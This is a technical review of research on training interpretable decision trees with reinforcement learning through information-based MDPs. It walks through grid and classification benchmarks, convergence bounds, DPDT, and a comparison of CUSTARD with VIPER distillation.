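The exact version succeeded, which shows that the asymmetric design is sound on these tasks. The failures come from approximation, and approximating the policy did at least as much damage as approximating the Q-function.

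Kohler and colleagues suggest that the feature bounds may be hard to generalise over. A neural network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which usually helps it learn, but in a tree, similar observations often need unrelated actions. The root bounds (0, 0, 1, 1) and the bounds (0, 0, 0.5, 1) after one test differ in a single number, yet the right action may be to test one feature in the first case and the other feature in the second. Updating a network's output for one of these observations also changes its output for the other, which doesn't happen in a table because the two are stored separately.

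### How the tests disappear

Kohler and colleagues observed that asymmetric PPO often converged to trees with no tests. They start their explanation with the gradient for a table policy, which multiplies each action's advantage by its current probability. An action that has become improbable therefore receives a very small update, even if it is the best one.

Tests are vulnerable to this because they raise the reward only through what the agent does next. At the start of training the agent's labels are random, so testing leads to no better labels than guessing blindly. If ζ is negative, testing then only lowers the reward, and the policy shifts towards guessing at the root. The agent then rarely tests, so it rarely visits the observations beyond a test and learns slowly which label to give there. The effect multiplies when a path has two tests. If the agent tests with a probability of 1%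 at both the root and the next node, only one decision in 10,000 gets past both tests.

The exact version also went through this phase. Its return stagnated and then recovered, because a gradient without errors points in the right direction even when it is tiny. Kohler and colleagues suspect that the errors in a learned Q-function are large enough that the policy never recovers. Their proposed remedy, an entropy-regularised update that drops the weighting by probability, works for classification tasks.

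This account fits a negative ζ better than the seven toy tasks. At ζ = 0.5, a test gives an immediate reward of 0.5, while guessing without testing gives 0 on average, so the first updates should make tests more probable. Kohler and colleagues describe the collapse as a common failure without tying it to a particular value of ζ. When ζ was large and positive, PPO tended to fail in the opposite way. At ζ = 0.8 on the iris and wine data sets, it usually learned to test forever.

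### The grid benchmark

The 2026 experiments tested control instead of classification and used tables instead of neural networks. Kohler and colleagues used the two-by-two grid with two tests, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1, for six actions in all. They created 100 versions of the problem, with ζ ranging from 0 to 1, and trained each algorithm 100 times on each version. The algorithms were Q-learning, Sarsa and a basic policy-gradient method, along with an asymmetric version of each. The exploration rate was 0.3 and the learning rate 0.1 where these applied, and the discount factor was 0.99 for both tests and moves.

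After training, they extracted a tree from each policy and counted how often each kind of tree appeared. The one-test tree is the best tree over almost the whole range, but no algorithm found it often. The most common result was a single leaf, which Q-learning produced in nearly all of its 100 runs at ζ = 0.5.

At ζ = 0.5, the best single-leaf tree earns about a third less than the one-test tree, whereas adding a redundant test on the left of the one-test tree would barely reduce its return. The asymmetric versions of Q-learning and Sarsa found the one-test tree more often than the ordinary versions did across the whole range of ζ.

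Kohler and colleagues also trained on 200 values of ζ between −1 and 2. The best policy is a single leaf when ζ is below 0 and endless testing when ζ is above 1. In the main text, they report that the algorithms consistently learned the best policy in both ranges, and conclude that the algorithms seem to find only trivial policies. But in the appendix, where they track the gap between each learned policy's return and the best return, they report that all the algorithms consistently closed it only for ζ above 1.

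Both statements could be true in a sense, because counting trees by depth ignores which action a leaf takes. A tree of depth 0 that always moves right or always moves down has a return of 49.75. One that always moves up or always moves left has a return of 25, because it collects reward only when the episode starts in the goal.

### Why Q-learning settles on a single leaf

A short calculation, not in the paper, shows why ordinary Q-learning ends up here. All four moves tie at the root, as they do in the left-hand leaf. Each move gives a reward of 1 if the agent is already in the goal and 0 otherwise, and each leads back to the root observation. If g is the share of root visits in which the agent is in the goal, every move gives an average reward of g.

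Suppose the agent always moves without testing. The value of the root is then g/(1 − γ), or 100g. If the agent tests once before moving, it earns ζ immediately and collects everything else one step later, which changes the value to ζ + γ × 100g. The difference between the two is

100g − (ζ + 99g) = g − ζ

Moving therefore looks better than testing whenever g is larger than ζ. The goal is absorbing, so in long episodes the agent spends nearly all its time there and g is close to 1. Q-learning should then choose a single leaf for almost every ζ below 1 and a test for ζ above 1, which matches the benchmark. The calculation leaves out the benefit of the test, which is to get the agent out of the lower-left cell. Ordinary Q-learning gives "right" and "down" the same value wherever the agent is, so information about the agent's position does not help it choose between them.

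Asymmetric Q-learning breaks these ties, but it can still move away from the one-test tree, even with correct values in U, because moving down without a test may have a higher average value at the root. With ζ = 0.5 and discounted tests, testing has the higher average only if the lower-left cell accounts for more than about a quarter of the root visits. A quarter of the episodes start in that cell, but the agent leaves it after one decision, so its share of root visits is much smaller unless episodes are very short.

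A constant exploration rate of 0.3 makes the algorithm more likely to abandon the tree, because the agent keeps trying "down" at the root. It nearly always does so from the goal, where "down" works.

### Success rates across many settings

Kohler and colleagues then tested whether better settings would help. They fixed ζ at 0.5 and ran each algorithm with many combinations of learning rate, exploration schedule, eligibility trace and starting values, using ten runs of one million steps for each combination. They compared the plain grid, the IBMDP with the full state visible, and the POIBMDP.

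Q-learning, tested with 192 combinations of settings, found the best policy in about 50% of runs on the plain grid and on the IBMDP, but in only 3% on the POIBMDP. If these percentages are shares of all 1,920 runs, they correspond to about 960 and 58 runs. This is uncertain because, for asymmetric Sarsa, the paper gives the divisor as 768, the number of combinations, instead of 7,680, the number of runs. The asymmetric algorithms had higher success rates on the POIBMDP than the ordinary ones.

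A grid with four cells is about the easiest control problem possible, and Q-learning solved it in all 100 runs within 10,000 steps in a separate experiment in the paper. The 50% success rate therefore means that many of the 192 combinations of settings were bad, such as those with very small learning rates. The percentages measure how much the outcome depends on the settings, and they underestimate what a well-tuned algorithm can do.

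The appendix gives the best combination for three algorithms on the POIBMDP:

| Algorithm | Combinations tried | Best result | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Q-learning | 768 | 10 of 10 runs | Learning rate 0.01 for the policy's Q-function and 0.1 for U |
| Asymmetric Sarsa | 768 | 10 of 10 runs | Learning rate 0.1 for the policy's Q-function and 0.005 for U |
| Policy gradient | 420 | 4 of 10 runs | Learning rate 0.05, entropy coefficient 0.1, softmax temperature 0.1, 2,000 episodes per update |

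With the right settings, two algorithms found the best tree in all ten runs. Some of this success comes from picking the best results among 768 combinations of settings. A combination that works 80% of the time has an 11% chance of ten successes in a row, so a few could look perfect by chance. Still, an algorithm that cannot learn the tree would not succeed ten times out of ten. The abstract and conclusion of the 2026 paper omit this result, although it qualifies their claim that reinforcement learning fails on the problem. The experiments support the claim that success depends heavily on settings that nobody would know in advance.

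Both asymmetric algorithms did best with an exploration rate that starts at 1 (entirely random actions) and then decays. The appendix's list of schedules omits this one and prints another twice, presumably by mistake. Decay probably helps because it keeps the tree from changing once the agent has found it. When the agent no longer tries "down" at the root, that action keeps the lower value it had earlier in training and cannot displace the test. The benchmark with 100 values of ζ held exploration at 0.3 throughout, which probably hurt both algorithms.

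Neither of the best combinations used eligibility traces, perhaps because a full-state target already provides much of the benefit of looking further ahead. The best learning rates give less guidance because the two algorithms favored opposite settings. In asymmetric Q-learning, U's learning rate was ten times that of the policy's Q-function, in line with the 2021 practice of giving the omniscient function the higher rate. In asymmetric Sarsa, U's rate was 20 times lower than the Q-function's.

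### Four causes

These experiments point to several causes, which affect different algorithms and different tasks.

| Cause | 2023 classification tasks | 2026 grid |
|---|---|---|
| A randomised policy can beat every tree | No | Yes |
| The states behind an observation depend on the policy | No | Yes |
| Tests become rare before they pay off | Yes | Possible for policy gradient |
| Neural networks approximate the policy or Q-function | Yes | No |

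Randomised policies cause problems only for methods that learn action probabilities. On the grid, they lead even a perfect policy-gradient method away from the one-test tree, which may be why the best of 420 policy-gradient combinations succeeded in only four runs out of ten. They cannot explain why Q-learning failed, because it searches for a deterministic policy.

Q-learning and Sarsa fail because of aliasing. The main evidence comes from comparing the IBMDP with the POIBMDP, which differ only in what the agent observes. Q-learning succeeded as often on the IBMDP as on the plain grid, so adding tests and bounds alone did not make the problem harder.

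But hiding the state also changes what the agent has to learn. On the IBMDP with ζ = 0.5, an agent that sees its position does best by never testing, so the problem reduces to the plain grid. On the POIBMDP, it must learn to make a test and then act on the outcome. The gap between 50% and 3% therefore reflects both aliasing and a harder policy to learn. Kohler and colleagues ran a better control on a classification task, where the agent also has to learn to test but aliasing does no harm. The ordinary tabular algorithms succeeded consistently on that task.

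The loss of exploration matters most for policy gradients, which explore only through the policy's own randomness. Q-learning with a fixed exploration rate of 0.3 keeps trying tests throughout training, yet its most consistent outcome was collapse to a single leaf. Continued exploration therefore does not prevent the collapse on the grid, and the good results with a decaying rate suggest that too much exploration late in training may even cause it.

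Approximation error did not affect the grid benchmark because every algorithm stored its values in tables. Sampling noise remained, but a million steps is a lot of experience for a problem with four cells.

### Whether the two diagnoses conflict

Kohler and two colleagues attributed training failures to approximation in 2023 and to partial observability in 2026. The two explanations are compatible because each study removed the cause that the other identified. In 2023, neural networks failed on tasks that had no harmful aliasing, and in 2026, tabular methods failed on a grid. The 2023 paper also limited its positive results to classification and called control problems an open question.

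The later paper's conclusion that good trees can be trained only without partial observability is nevertheless too strong. Training on the grid succeeded ten times out of ten, though the problem was small and success was hard to achieve. Even without partial observability, PPO and TRPO could not reliably learn 16-point classification tasks with neural networks. Someone who trains a neural network on an IBMDP for a control problem, as Topin and colleagues did, faces both difficulties, and neither study measured their combined effect.

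### What the experiments leave out

The tasks are tiny, and it is unclear whether larger ones would be harder. More features and thresholds would give the agent more to search through. But the grid is unusually awkward, and tests would look more valuable in a control problem where a wrong action sets the agent back by more than one step.

Neither the grid benchmark nor the appendices of the 2026 paper include an experiment with different discount factors for base actions and tests. The grid uses 0.99 for both, and the CartPole experiments use 1 for both. The CartPole choice matches the 2021 settings for DQN and PPO. Of the nine combinations of algorithm and task in 2021, only MFEC on CartPole used two values, 0.99 for base actions and 1 for tests.

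The choice could matter a lot on the grid. With undiscounted tests and ζ = −0.01, as in the 2021 scheme, asymmetric Q-learning needs only about 1% of root visits to come from the lower-left cell to keep the test, instead of about a quarter. Ten-move episodes would be short enough to meet this requirement under the 2021 scheme but not under the 2026 one. Policy-gradient methods would gain less, because the coin toss still does slightly better than the one-test tree. Kohler and colleagues did not run the grid with these settings, so their 3% success rate for Q-learning may not carry over to the original method.

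## Classification, where the difficulty disappears

On the grid, the states hidden behind an observation depend on the policy, which caused errors even in algorithms with correct values. Supervised classification, the task of giving each data point its correct label, does not have this problem. In 2023, Kohler and colleagues proved that learning a classification tree in an IBMDP is equivalent to solving a fully observable MDP.

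### A data set as a control problem

Any data set can be converted in the same way as the 16-point tasks. Each data point is a state, and each label is an action that earns 1 if correct and −1 if wrong. The environment then draws the next point at random from the whole data set, whatever the agent answers.

A classifier with accuracy a receives an average reward of 2a − 1 per answer, so its expected return is (2a − 1)/(1 − γ). The policy with the highest return is therefore the most accurate classifier. With γ = 0.99, a perfect classifier has a return of 100, one that is right 90% of the time has 80, and one that guesses between two equally common classes has 0.

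The IBMDP adds feature bounds and tests to this problem in the usual way. The agent tests the features of a point it cannot see and then labels it, so its policy is a classification tree.

### Why the hidden point can be averaged out

The proof rests on what the agent can infer about the hidden point from the bounds:

1. At the root, every data point is equally likely. The random draw ignores the agent's last answer, so nothing the agent did earlier can affect it.
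2. A test leaves the point in place and rules out the points on the other side of the threshold. The agent chose the test from the bounds alone, so it was just as likely to make this test for any other point within them. The points that remain are therefore still equally likely.
3. Repeating step 2 gives the same result for any bounds the agent can reach. The hidden point is equally likely to be any data point within those bounds, whatever policy the agent follows.
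4. Each label therefore has a fixed average reward at each set of bounds, and each test has fixed probabilities for its two outcomes.

These numbers define an MDP whose states are the bounds themselves, which Kohler and colleagues call the Observation-IBMDP. They come from counting data points:

- A label's reward is the number of points within the bounds that have this label, minus the number that don't, divided by the total. The next state is the root.
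- A test's reward is ζ. The probability of each outcome is the share of the points within the bounds that fall on that side of the threshold.

The published proof then shows, one time step at a time, that a policy reaches each set of bounds with the same probability in the IBMDP and the Observation-IBMDP, so the policy's return is the same in both.

No randomised policy can beat the best tree, because the problem is now an ordinary MDP. Memory doesn't help either, because earlier answers carry no information about the current point. A single policy is also optimal at all the bounds.

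In a control problem, the argument fails at step 1 because the agent's action determines the next state. The proof only requires the next state to be independent of the current state and action, so the actions need not be labels. In their 2026 paper, Kohler and colleagues describe the favourable cases as base MDPs with uniform transitions, such as classification. Recommending one article to each of a stream of unrelated visitors would also qualify.

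### Four points worked through

The 2026 paper illustrates this with a task of four data points at the cell centres of the two-by-two grid. The two points on the left are labelled green, say, and the two on the right red. The agent can test x ≤ 1 or y ≤ 1, and the best tree tests only x ≤ 1.

The values below follow from the rewards of 1 and −1 used in 2023, with ζ = 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.99 for both tests and labels, and are not in the paper. There are nine possible observations, because each of the two features is either untested, low or high.

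At the root, two points are green and two are red, so either label has an average reward of 0. Once the agent knows that x ≤ 1, both remaining points are green, and that label earns 1 for certain. After a test of y, one green and one red point remain, so the agent has gained nothing. The value V of the root under the one-test tree satisfies

V = ζ + γ(1 + γV)

which gives V = (ζ + γ)/(1 − γ²) = 74.87. The Q-values for the optimal policy are:

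| What the agent knows | Label green | Label red | Test x | Test y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.13 | 74.13 | 74.87 | 74.63 |
| x ≤ 1 | 75.13 | 73.13 | 74.87 | 74.87 |
| x > 1 | 73.13 | 75.13 | 74.87 | 74.87 |
| Only y | 74.13 | 74.13 | 74.87 | 74.63 |

The values are the same whether the agent knows both x and y or only x. Taking the best action in each row the agent reaches gives the one-test tree. At the root, the value of testing is 0.75 higher than that of labeling immediately. On the grid, moving without a test looked better than testing even when the agent was already following the best tree, which could lead an algorithm to abandon that tree. This problem does not arise in the classification task.

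The one-test tree is optimal here for every ζ between −0.99 and 1. Below that range a single leaf is best, and above it endless testing is best. On harder data sets the upper limit is lower. A tree that makes the same number of tests for every point beats endless testing only if its average reward per label is greater than ζ, so its accuracy must exceed (1 + ζ)/2. This requires accuracy above 75% at ζ = 0.5 and above 90% at ζ = 0.8.

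### Ordinary algorithms on classification tasks

Kohler and colleagues trained ordinary Q-learning, Sarsa and a policy-gradient method on the four-point task with 200 values of ζ between 0 and 1. They left out the asymmetric versions, which have no purpose when no relevant information is hidden from the learner. The algorithms consistently found the optimal tree. The researchers take this as evidence that partial observability is the main obstacle to learning trees for control.

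However, the four-point task is about as easy as classification can be, because one test is enough and the reward comes at the next step. The 2023 report *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* used 16-point tasks whose best trees need two tests on every path. These tasks are also fully observable once the hidden point is averaged out. Q-learning and Sarsa did not solve them, but policy iteration, which repeatedly computes a policy's exact values and improves the policy, consistently did. The report gives no settings for the failed runs, so better-tuned versions might have succeeded. Even without partial observability, the learner must still discover a sequence of tests that is rewarded only at its end.

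### Entropy-regularised policy iteration

Entropy-regularised policy iteration is the remedy that Kohler and colleagues proposed in 2023 for the disappearance of tests during training. It drops the two weights that shrink ordinary policy-gradient updates, which are the action's probability and the observation's share of visits. The policy is a table of preferences θ(o, a), and the probability of an action is proportional to exp θ(o, a). In each round, the algorithm evaluates the current policy and updates every entry:

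θ(o, a) ← θ(o, a) + η A(o, a)

Here η is the step size and A(o, a) is the advantage of action a, averaged over the data points within the bounds o. In an IBMDP for a control problem, this average depends on the policy, but in classification it is a plain average over a fixed set of points.

The same update results from choosing, at each observation, the policy that maximizes expected Q-value minus a penalty for departing from the previous policy. The preferences are therefore running totals of the advantages from all earlier rounds, so random errors in the estimates tend to average out.

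The four-point task shows the difference when ζ = −0.01. If the agent starts with equal probabilities for its four actions, every observation has a value of −0.5. At the root, a label has an advantage of 0.005 and a test has −0.005, so the first update makes guessing slightly more probable. But where the agent knows that x ≤ 1, "green" has an advantage of 1.005. With η = 1, the update raises the probability of "green" there from 25% to 54%.

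In the second round, testing x at the root already leads to better labels. Its advantage is 0.40, while every other action at the root has an advantage of about −0.13, so the algorithm has found the useful test. The ordinary gradient would instead multiply the 1.005 by the action's probability of 0.25 and by that observation's share of the agent's visits, which is about 8% and shrinks further as the agent tests less.

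With neural networks, this method uses a lot of memory because it has to keep the Q-functions of all earlier rounds. With a depth cap, the algorithm only needs to store a table of running totals.

### What the convergence bound covers

Kohler and colleagues proved a bound on how far the method can fall short. Let J* be the return of the best tree and J the highest return among the policies of the first K rounds. With |A| actions, counting both tests and labels, and rewards between Rmin and Rmax, their proof gives

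J* − J ≤ √(2 ln |A|) × (Rmax − Rmin) / (2 (1 − γ)² √K)

The published bound has (1 − γ) to the power 3/2 instead of 2, because a square root in the formula for the best step size covers one factor too many. At γ = 0.99, the corrected bound is ten times larger.

The bound shows that the shortfall goes to zero at least as fast as 1/√K. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions and doesn't depend on the number of observations or the depth cap. It is far too pessimistic to predict training time. On the four-point task, guaranteeing a return within 1 of the optimum would require about 277 million rounds, but the algorithm already favours the right test after two.

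In another respect the bound is too optimistic, because it counts rounds but ignores the computation in each one. Every round needs the exact advantage of every action at every observation. For a data set with 13 features and one threshold per test (p = 1), there can be up to 703 observations with at most two tests per path, and up to 475,255 with at most four. The bound also assumes exact Q-values.

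It applies to randomised policies, but Kohler and colleagues show that in classification, taking the action with the largest advantage at each observation gives a deterministic policy that is at least as good. On the grid, the same kind of conversion could lower the return.

### Iris and wine

Kohler and colleagues then compared entropy-regularised policy iteration with asymmetric PPO and CART on two small data sets. Iris has 150 flowers with four features, wine has 178 samples with 13, and both have three classes. For each data set, they ran PPO only with the three values of ζ for which policy iteration had produced different trees.

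Policy iteration always had a higher return in the IBMDP than PPO. Their returns were close at ζ = 0.8, where PPO usually learned to test forever. The accuracy condition explains why this mistake is easy to make. At that setting, endless testing has a return of 80, while a tree that makes two tests for every point and is 95% accurate has a return of only 83.3.

CART was usually more accurate than policy iteration, because the IBMDP allowed only midpoint tests (p = 1). If the best boundary lies at 0.3 on a feature that runs from 0 to 1, CART can split there with one test. The IBMDP agent must test 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375 before it can test 0.3125, and each test adds a level to the tree. The results therefore don't show how well policy iteration would do with equally fine thresholds.

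On iris, raising ζ only added splits to the same basic tree, and Kohler and colleagues concluded that a greedy algorithm would have done just as well. On wine, the trees for ζ = −0.6 and ζ = 0.8 used completely different features. CART kept its first split when it was allowed a second level. It chooses each split without considering the ones below it, so it cannot replace a first split that combines badly with them.

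*Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* used a neural network instead of a table on the Observation-IBMDP. Its algorithm is a DQN that must choose a label once it reaches a depth cap of four or five tests. It produced trees with two to eight tests across six values of ζ on wine, diabetes and banknote data sets. CUSTARD, which had no cap, produced either very small trees or large ones with up to 13 tests, and generally never stopped testing when ζ was 0.6 or higher.

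Some of that difference is due to the set-up. At ζ = 1, one of the six values, even a perfect tree cannot beat endless testing, so CUSTARD's choice of endless testing was correct. The capped DQN could not test forever at any value of ζ. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from averaging out the hidden point and how much came from the cap.

### Other sequential formulations

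Building a classification tree through a sequence of decisions is an older idea than the IBMDP. In 1998, Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner formulated decision-tree learning as a POMDP. In 2015, Abhinav Garlapati and colleagues used Q-learning to build trees from one data point at a time, with features that take a few fixed values. Kohler, Akrour and Preux have described this method as fully observable in one paper and as partially observable in another. The distinction makes little difference for classification, because the hidden data point can be averaged out.

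Whether such a method produces a single fixed tree depends on what the agent learns from each query. A threshold test has two outcomes, so a deterministic policy that uses only those outcomes is a binary tree. Reading a feature with a few possible values also gives a tree, with one branch per value. In classification with costly features, the agent receives a penalty for learning a feature's exact value. If that value is continuous and a neural network uses it to choose the next query, the policy can respond differently to every value, and in general no small tree describes it.

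### Building the whole tree from subsets of the data

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2023), in *Breiman meets Bellman*, used a different method that always produces one fixed tree. A state is a node of the unfinished tree, described by its depth and the subset of the data that reaches it. At each node the agent either splits the subset or assigns a label. Splitting gives a reward of −α and moves the agent to the left or right subset, with probability equal to that subset's share of the points. Assigning a label ends the episode, with a reward of minus the fraction of the subset's points that are mislabeled. There is no discounting.

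The return of a policy is then

−(share of training points misclassified + α × average number of tests per point)

Each additional test per point must therefore reduce the error rate by more than α to be worthwhile. With α = 0.01, that is one percentage point. This makes α easier to interpret than ζ in an IBMDP with discounted tests. The agent also cannot benefit from testing endlessly, because a test never earns a positive reward and the episode ends after a fixed number of levels.

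The states are almost the same as in the Observation-IBMDP, since a set of bounds also picks out a subset of the data. The main practical difference is that the thresholds come from the data points instead of a fixed grid.

Trying every possible split at every node would take too long, so the algorithm, Dynamic Programming Decision Trees (DPDT), considers only a few. At each node it runs CART on the current subset and uses every split in the resulting tree as a candidate. It then works backwards from the labels to find the best combination of candidate splits. If CART is limited to one split, DPDT builds the ordinary greedy tree.

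DPDT can do better than CART on data in a checkerboard pattern, where the lower-left and upper-right quarters of a square have one label and the remaining two have another. Any first split leaves an even mixture on both sides, so CART picks one more or less at random, for example x ≤ 0.3. It then splits both sides at y ≤ 0.5 and still misclassifies some points at depth 2. DPDT also tries the candidate y ≤ 0.5 as the first split, and can then separate the classes perfectly with x ≤ 0.5 on each side. Kohler and colleagues also prove that DPDT's training loss is never higher than CART's.

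### Accuracy and running time

They tested DPDT on 16 data sets with trees of depth 3, comparing it with CART, CUSTARD and an exact solver that finds the best possible tree. The table gives training accuracy on four of the data sets and the number of candidate splits that the solver and DPDT evaluated.

| Data set | Exact solver | DPDT | CART | CUSTARD | Splits, solver | Splits, DPDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
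| Room | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.968 | 0.715 | about 1 million | 16,100 |
| Bean | 0.871 | 0.853 | 0.777 | 0.182 | 5 million | 25,900 |
| Segment | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.574 | 0.137 | 2 million | 16,300 |
| Fault | 0.682 | 0.674 | 0.553 | 0.303 | 900 million | 24,200 |

DPDT matched the solver to three decimal places on four of the 16 data sets. It reached 97.9% of the best accuracy on bean and 98.8% on fault, so the paper's claim of 99% on every data set is slightly too strong. It also saved computation, evaluating about 37,000 times fewer splits than the solver on fault but only three times fewer on a data set with three features.

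CUSTARD was less accurate than CART on all 16 data sets. Kohler and colleagues implemented one version themselves, based on DQN, trained it until it converged, and averaged the results over five runs. These results don't rule out better ones with other settings. But there is little reason to use reinforcement learning from single data points when the whole data set is available and counting gives the exact probabilities.

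High training accuracy doesn't guarantee good predictions on new data. In an appendix, Kohler and colleagues compare depth-5 trees on 18 regression data sets, where the task is to predict a number. On held-out data, DPDT scored higher than CART on 11 of them, tied on two and scored lower on five. On classification benchmarks, after 100 rounds of tuning, DPDT's trees predicted new data better than trees from either CART or an optimal-tree solver.

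DPDT's advantage was negligible on the largest problem, a network-intrusion data set with five million rows. At depth 10, DPDT reached 91.30% accuracy in 340 seconds, while CART reached 91.29% in 25 seconds. Another optimal-tree solver, which must first convert the features to binary, reached about 65% in over 5,600 seconds.

### Using classification to learn control

None of these exact methods carries over directly to control, because they need a data set that stays the same while the tree changes. The two 2023 papers on IBMDPs for classification describe finding convergent algorithms for control as an open question and suggest imitation learning as an intermediate step. Each round of VIPER is already a classification problem, because CART fits a tree to a fixed set of labelled states. Replacing CART with a better tree learner might produce a tree that matches the expert's choices more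 closely at the same depth, but the drawbacks of imitation would remain.

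## Tree size and return compared with distillation

A tree can copy an expert's choices closely and still get a much lower return than the best tree of its size, which is the argument for training the tree on the task itself.

### What imitation can cost

Kohler and colleagues demonstrate this on the two-by-two grid, using the expert that goes left in the goal cell. That expert takes three different actions, but a tree with two leaves can represent only two.

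They picture a suboptimal one-test tree, which goes right if x ≤ 1 and left otherwise. Copying the expert can easily produce this tree because the expert reaches the goal within two moves and stays there, so nearly all its recorded actions are "left", and these outnumber the few "down" actions in the right-hand leaf. But from the upper-right cell, "left" takes the agent to the upper-left cell, and the tree then sends it back. Under the grid's rules, this tree has a return of 49.75, no better than a single leaf. A five-node tree could copy the expert perfectly and get the full return of 99.0, but a three-node tree can get that return too. In this example, imitation therefore leads to either a lower return or a larger tree than necessary.

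When researchers know a problem's transition probabilities, they can measure this loss by using a solver to search for the best tree of a given depth. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) cites such a result by Vos and Verwer, whose exact solver could find better small trees than imitation did, though it needed hours to overtake VIPER on a tic-tac-toe problem.

The grid shows that the loss can occur, but the results there do not support the IBMDP as a remedy. VIPER found the optimal tree almost every time when the expert broke ties at random, whereas the algorithms trained on the IBMDP version of the grid mostly ended with a single leaf.

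### The 2021 comparison with VIPER

Topin and colleagues compared CUSTARD with VIPER on CartPole, PrereqWorld and PotholeWorld, with 50 trials for each method and task. They gave VIPER a DQN expert in one set of trials and an exact expert in another. They computed the exact expert by backward induction, which works back from the end of the task to find an optimal policy and requires the transition probabilities. The table gives average final rewards and tree depths, with standard deviations in brackets.

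| Measure | VIPER, DQN expert | VIPER, exact expert | CUSTARD, DQN | CUSTARD, PPO | CUSTARD, episodic control | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole reward | 200.00 (0.00) | 200.00 (0.00) | 198.72 (4.74) | 199.32 (3.23) | 200.00 (0.00) | 200 |
| PrereqWorld reward | −4.00 (0.00) | −4.00 (0.00) | −4.08 (0.34) | −4.04 (0.20) | −4.00 (0.00) | −4 |
| PrereqWorld depth | 5.70 (0.62) | 6.00 (0.00) | 4.28 (0.67) | 4.16 (0.47) | 3.92 (0.27) | |
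| PotholeWorld reward | 46.30 (0.39) | 46.31 (1.32) | 46.92 (2.14) | 45.39 (0.42) | 49.18 (1.04) | 50 |
| PotholeWorld depth | 6.00 (0.61) | 9.18 (1.08) | 5.36 (1.41) | 1.04 (0.75) | 9.74 (0.49) | |

CartPole could not have shown an advantage for CUSTARD, because Topin and colleagues limited every tree to depth 2 and VIPER already had a perfect score. VIPER also needed much less training, since its DQN expert trained for 100,000 steps while the episodic-control version of CUSTARD ran for a million episodes.

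### PrereqWorld and the size of the tree

On PrereqWorld, the CUSTARD trees were clearly smaller. The version in the table has seven items, two of which are not needed to make the goal item. The goal item requires two others, and each of those requires one more, so the agent has to take five different actions. Each of the first four gives a reward of −1.

Under the published rules, solving the task takes five different actions, so a tree needs at least five leaves, or nine nodes. A nine-node tree of depth 3 does solve the task, and with the penalty of −0.01 per test it is also the best tree in the IBMDP. For the episodic-control version, a mean depth of 3.92 and a standard deviation of 0.27 are possible only if four trials produced trees of depth 3 and 46 produced trees of depth 4. So even on its best task, the method usually produced a tree one level deeper than necessary.

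VIPER's trees were deeper still. With the exact expert, all 50 had depth 6. A path with six tests on seven yes-or-no features must check at least one of the two useless items. The trees probably tested these items because Topin and colleagues broke the expert's ties between equally good actions at random on PrereqWorld. The expert might start with one branch of the recipe in one state and with the other branch in a state that differs only in a useless item, and a tree has to test that item to copy both choices.

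Breaking ties in a fixed order would have removed this source of complexity, so part of the gap in size comes from the choice of expert. Random tie-breaking helped VIPER on the grid but probably hurt it here. Someone distilling a tree cannot know in advance which tie-breaking rule will give the simplest expert. CUSTARD needs no such rule because it gains nothing from reproducing arbitrary choices.

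Topin and colleagues then varied the number of items, m, up to ten, again with 50 trials per setting. Both methods earned the same reward at every size, but CUSTARD's trees were smaller from four items upwards, and the gap grew with m. This may be because an expert has to choose an action in every state, including those where the choice is arbitrary, and a tree that copies it faithfully inherits some of these choices. Going from seven to ten items raises the number of states from 128 to 1,024, but the smallest optimal tree for the recipe grows only from nine nodes to 13.

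Producing smaller trees did not shorten training. With m items, the episodic-control version trained for 2,000 × 2^m episodes, or 256,000 for seven items and about two million for ten.

The comparison also uses VIPER's trees without simplifying them after training. Topin and colleagues list no pruning step in their settings, and CART normally keeps splitting until each leaf contains a single action, so some of the extra nodes might have been easy to remove.

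### What the PotholeWorld rewards mean

A single leaf that always stays in the first lane earns about 45 on PotholeWorld, so the rewards in the table are best read as gains over that figure, where the maximum gain is 5. VIPER gained about 1.3, while CUSTARD gained 1.9 with DQN, 4.2 with episodic control and almost nothing with PPO.

The other two lanes give the full distance as reward but contain 34 potholes, each of which reduces the return by 5. Driving the whole road in the first lane also reduces the return by 5, so a tree that hits one pothole per episode in the faster lanes is no better than a single leaf. The potholes are all more than one unit apart and no move is longer than one unit, so at every position at least one of the two faster lanes is safe. An agent that tests its position precisely enough can therefore reach a return of 50.

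Given the published pothole positions, a perfect policy must switch lanes 17 times. These switches divide the road into 18 stretches, so the policy's tree needs at least 18 leaves and a depth of at least 5. Some switches leave little room for error. For example, between the potholes at 46.81 and 47.87, the agent must change lanes at a position between 46.81 and 46.87.

Episodic control came close to the best reward, but its trees were nearly twice as deep as the minimum and slightly deeper than VIPER's. Topin and colleagues report that CUSTARD generally tends to produce shorter trees, but its best result on this task is an exception. Finer thresholds may also have contributed to the high reward. The episodic-control version had ten thresholds per test, while the DQN and PPO versions had three, so the table does not separate their effect from that of the learning algorithm.

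With the exact expert, CUSTARD's lead of 2.9 over VIPER is still large, at about 12 times its standard error. The DQN version leads VIPER with a DQN expert by 0.6, only about twice the standard error, which is weak evidence given how much tuning the CUSTARD versions received.

Topin and colleagues write that the exact expert attains the optimal reward of 50, yet the VIPER trees, with an average depth of 9.18, scored 3.7 points lower. That amounts to hitting one pothole in about three of every four episodes. The paper does not explain the loss, though the narrow margins for switching lanes may account for part of it.

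### Trees of a fixed depth

Topin and colleagues also limited tree depth on PotholeWorld, comparing CUSTARD trained with episodic control against VIPER with an exact expert. CUSTARD's trees had higher returns at every depth limit. When a tree was too shallow to avoid the potholes, CUSTARD's policy drove in the first lane, while VIPER still imitated an expert that drives in the other two.

The smallest possible tree, a single leaf, always picks the same lane. Its best choice is the first lane, which earns about 45. An expert that earns 50 never uses that lane, so a single-leaf tree distilled from it has to pick the second or third. Based on the published pothole positions, staying in the second lane earns about −45, and staying in the third earns between −25 and −20, depending on whether a pothole at the starting line counts.

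The difference persists with more tests. The third lane has no potholes between 4.53 and 17.45, so a tree with two tests can use that lane from 4.53 to 16.45 and the first lane everywhere else. Its return is between 46.2 and 46.5, depending on how the last move is counted. VIPER's unrestricted trees needed a depth of about nine to reach the same return.

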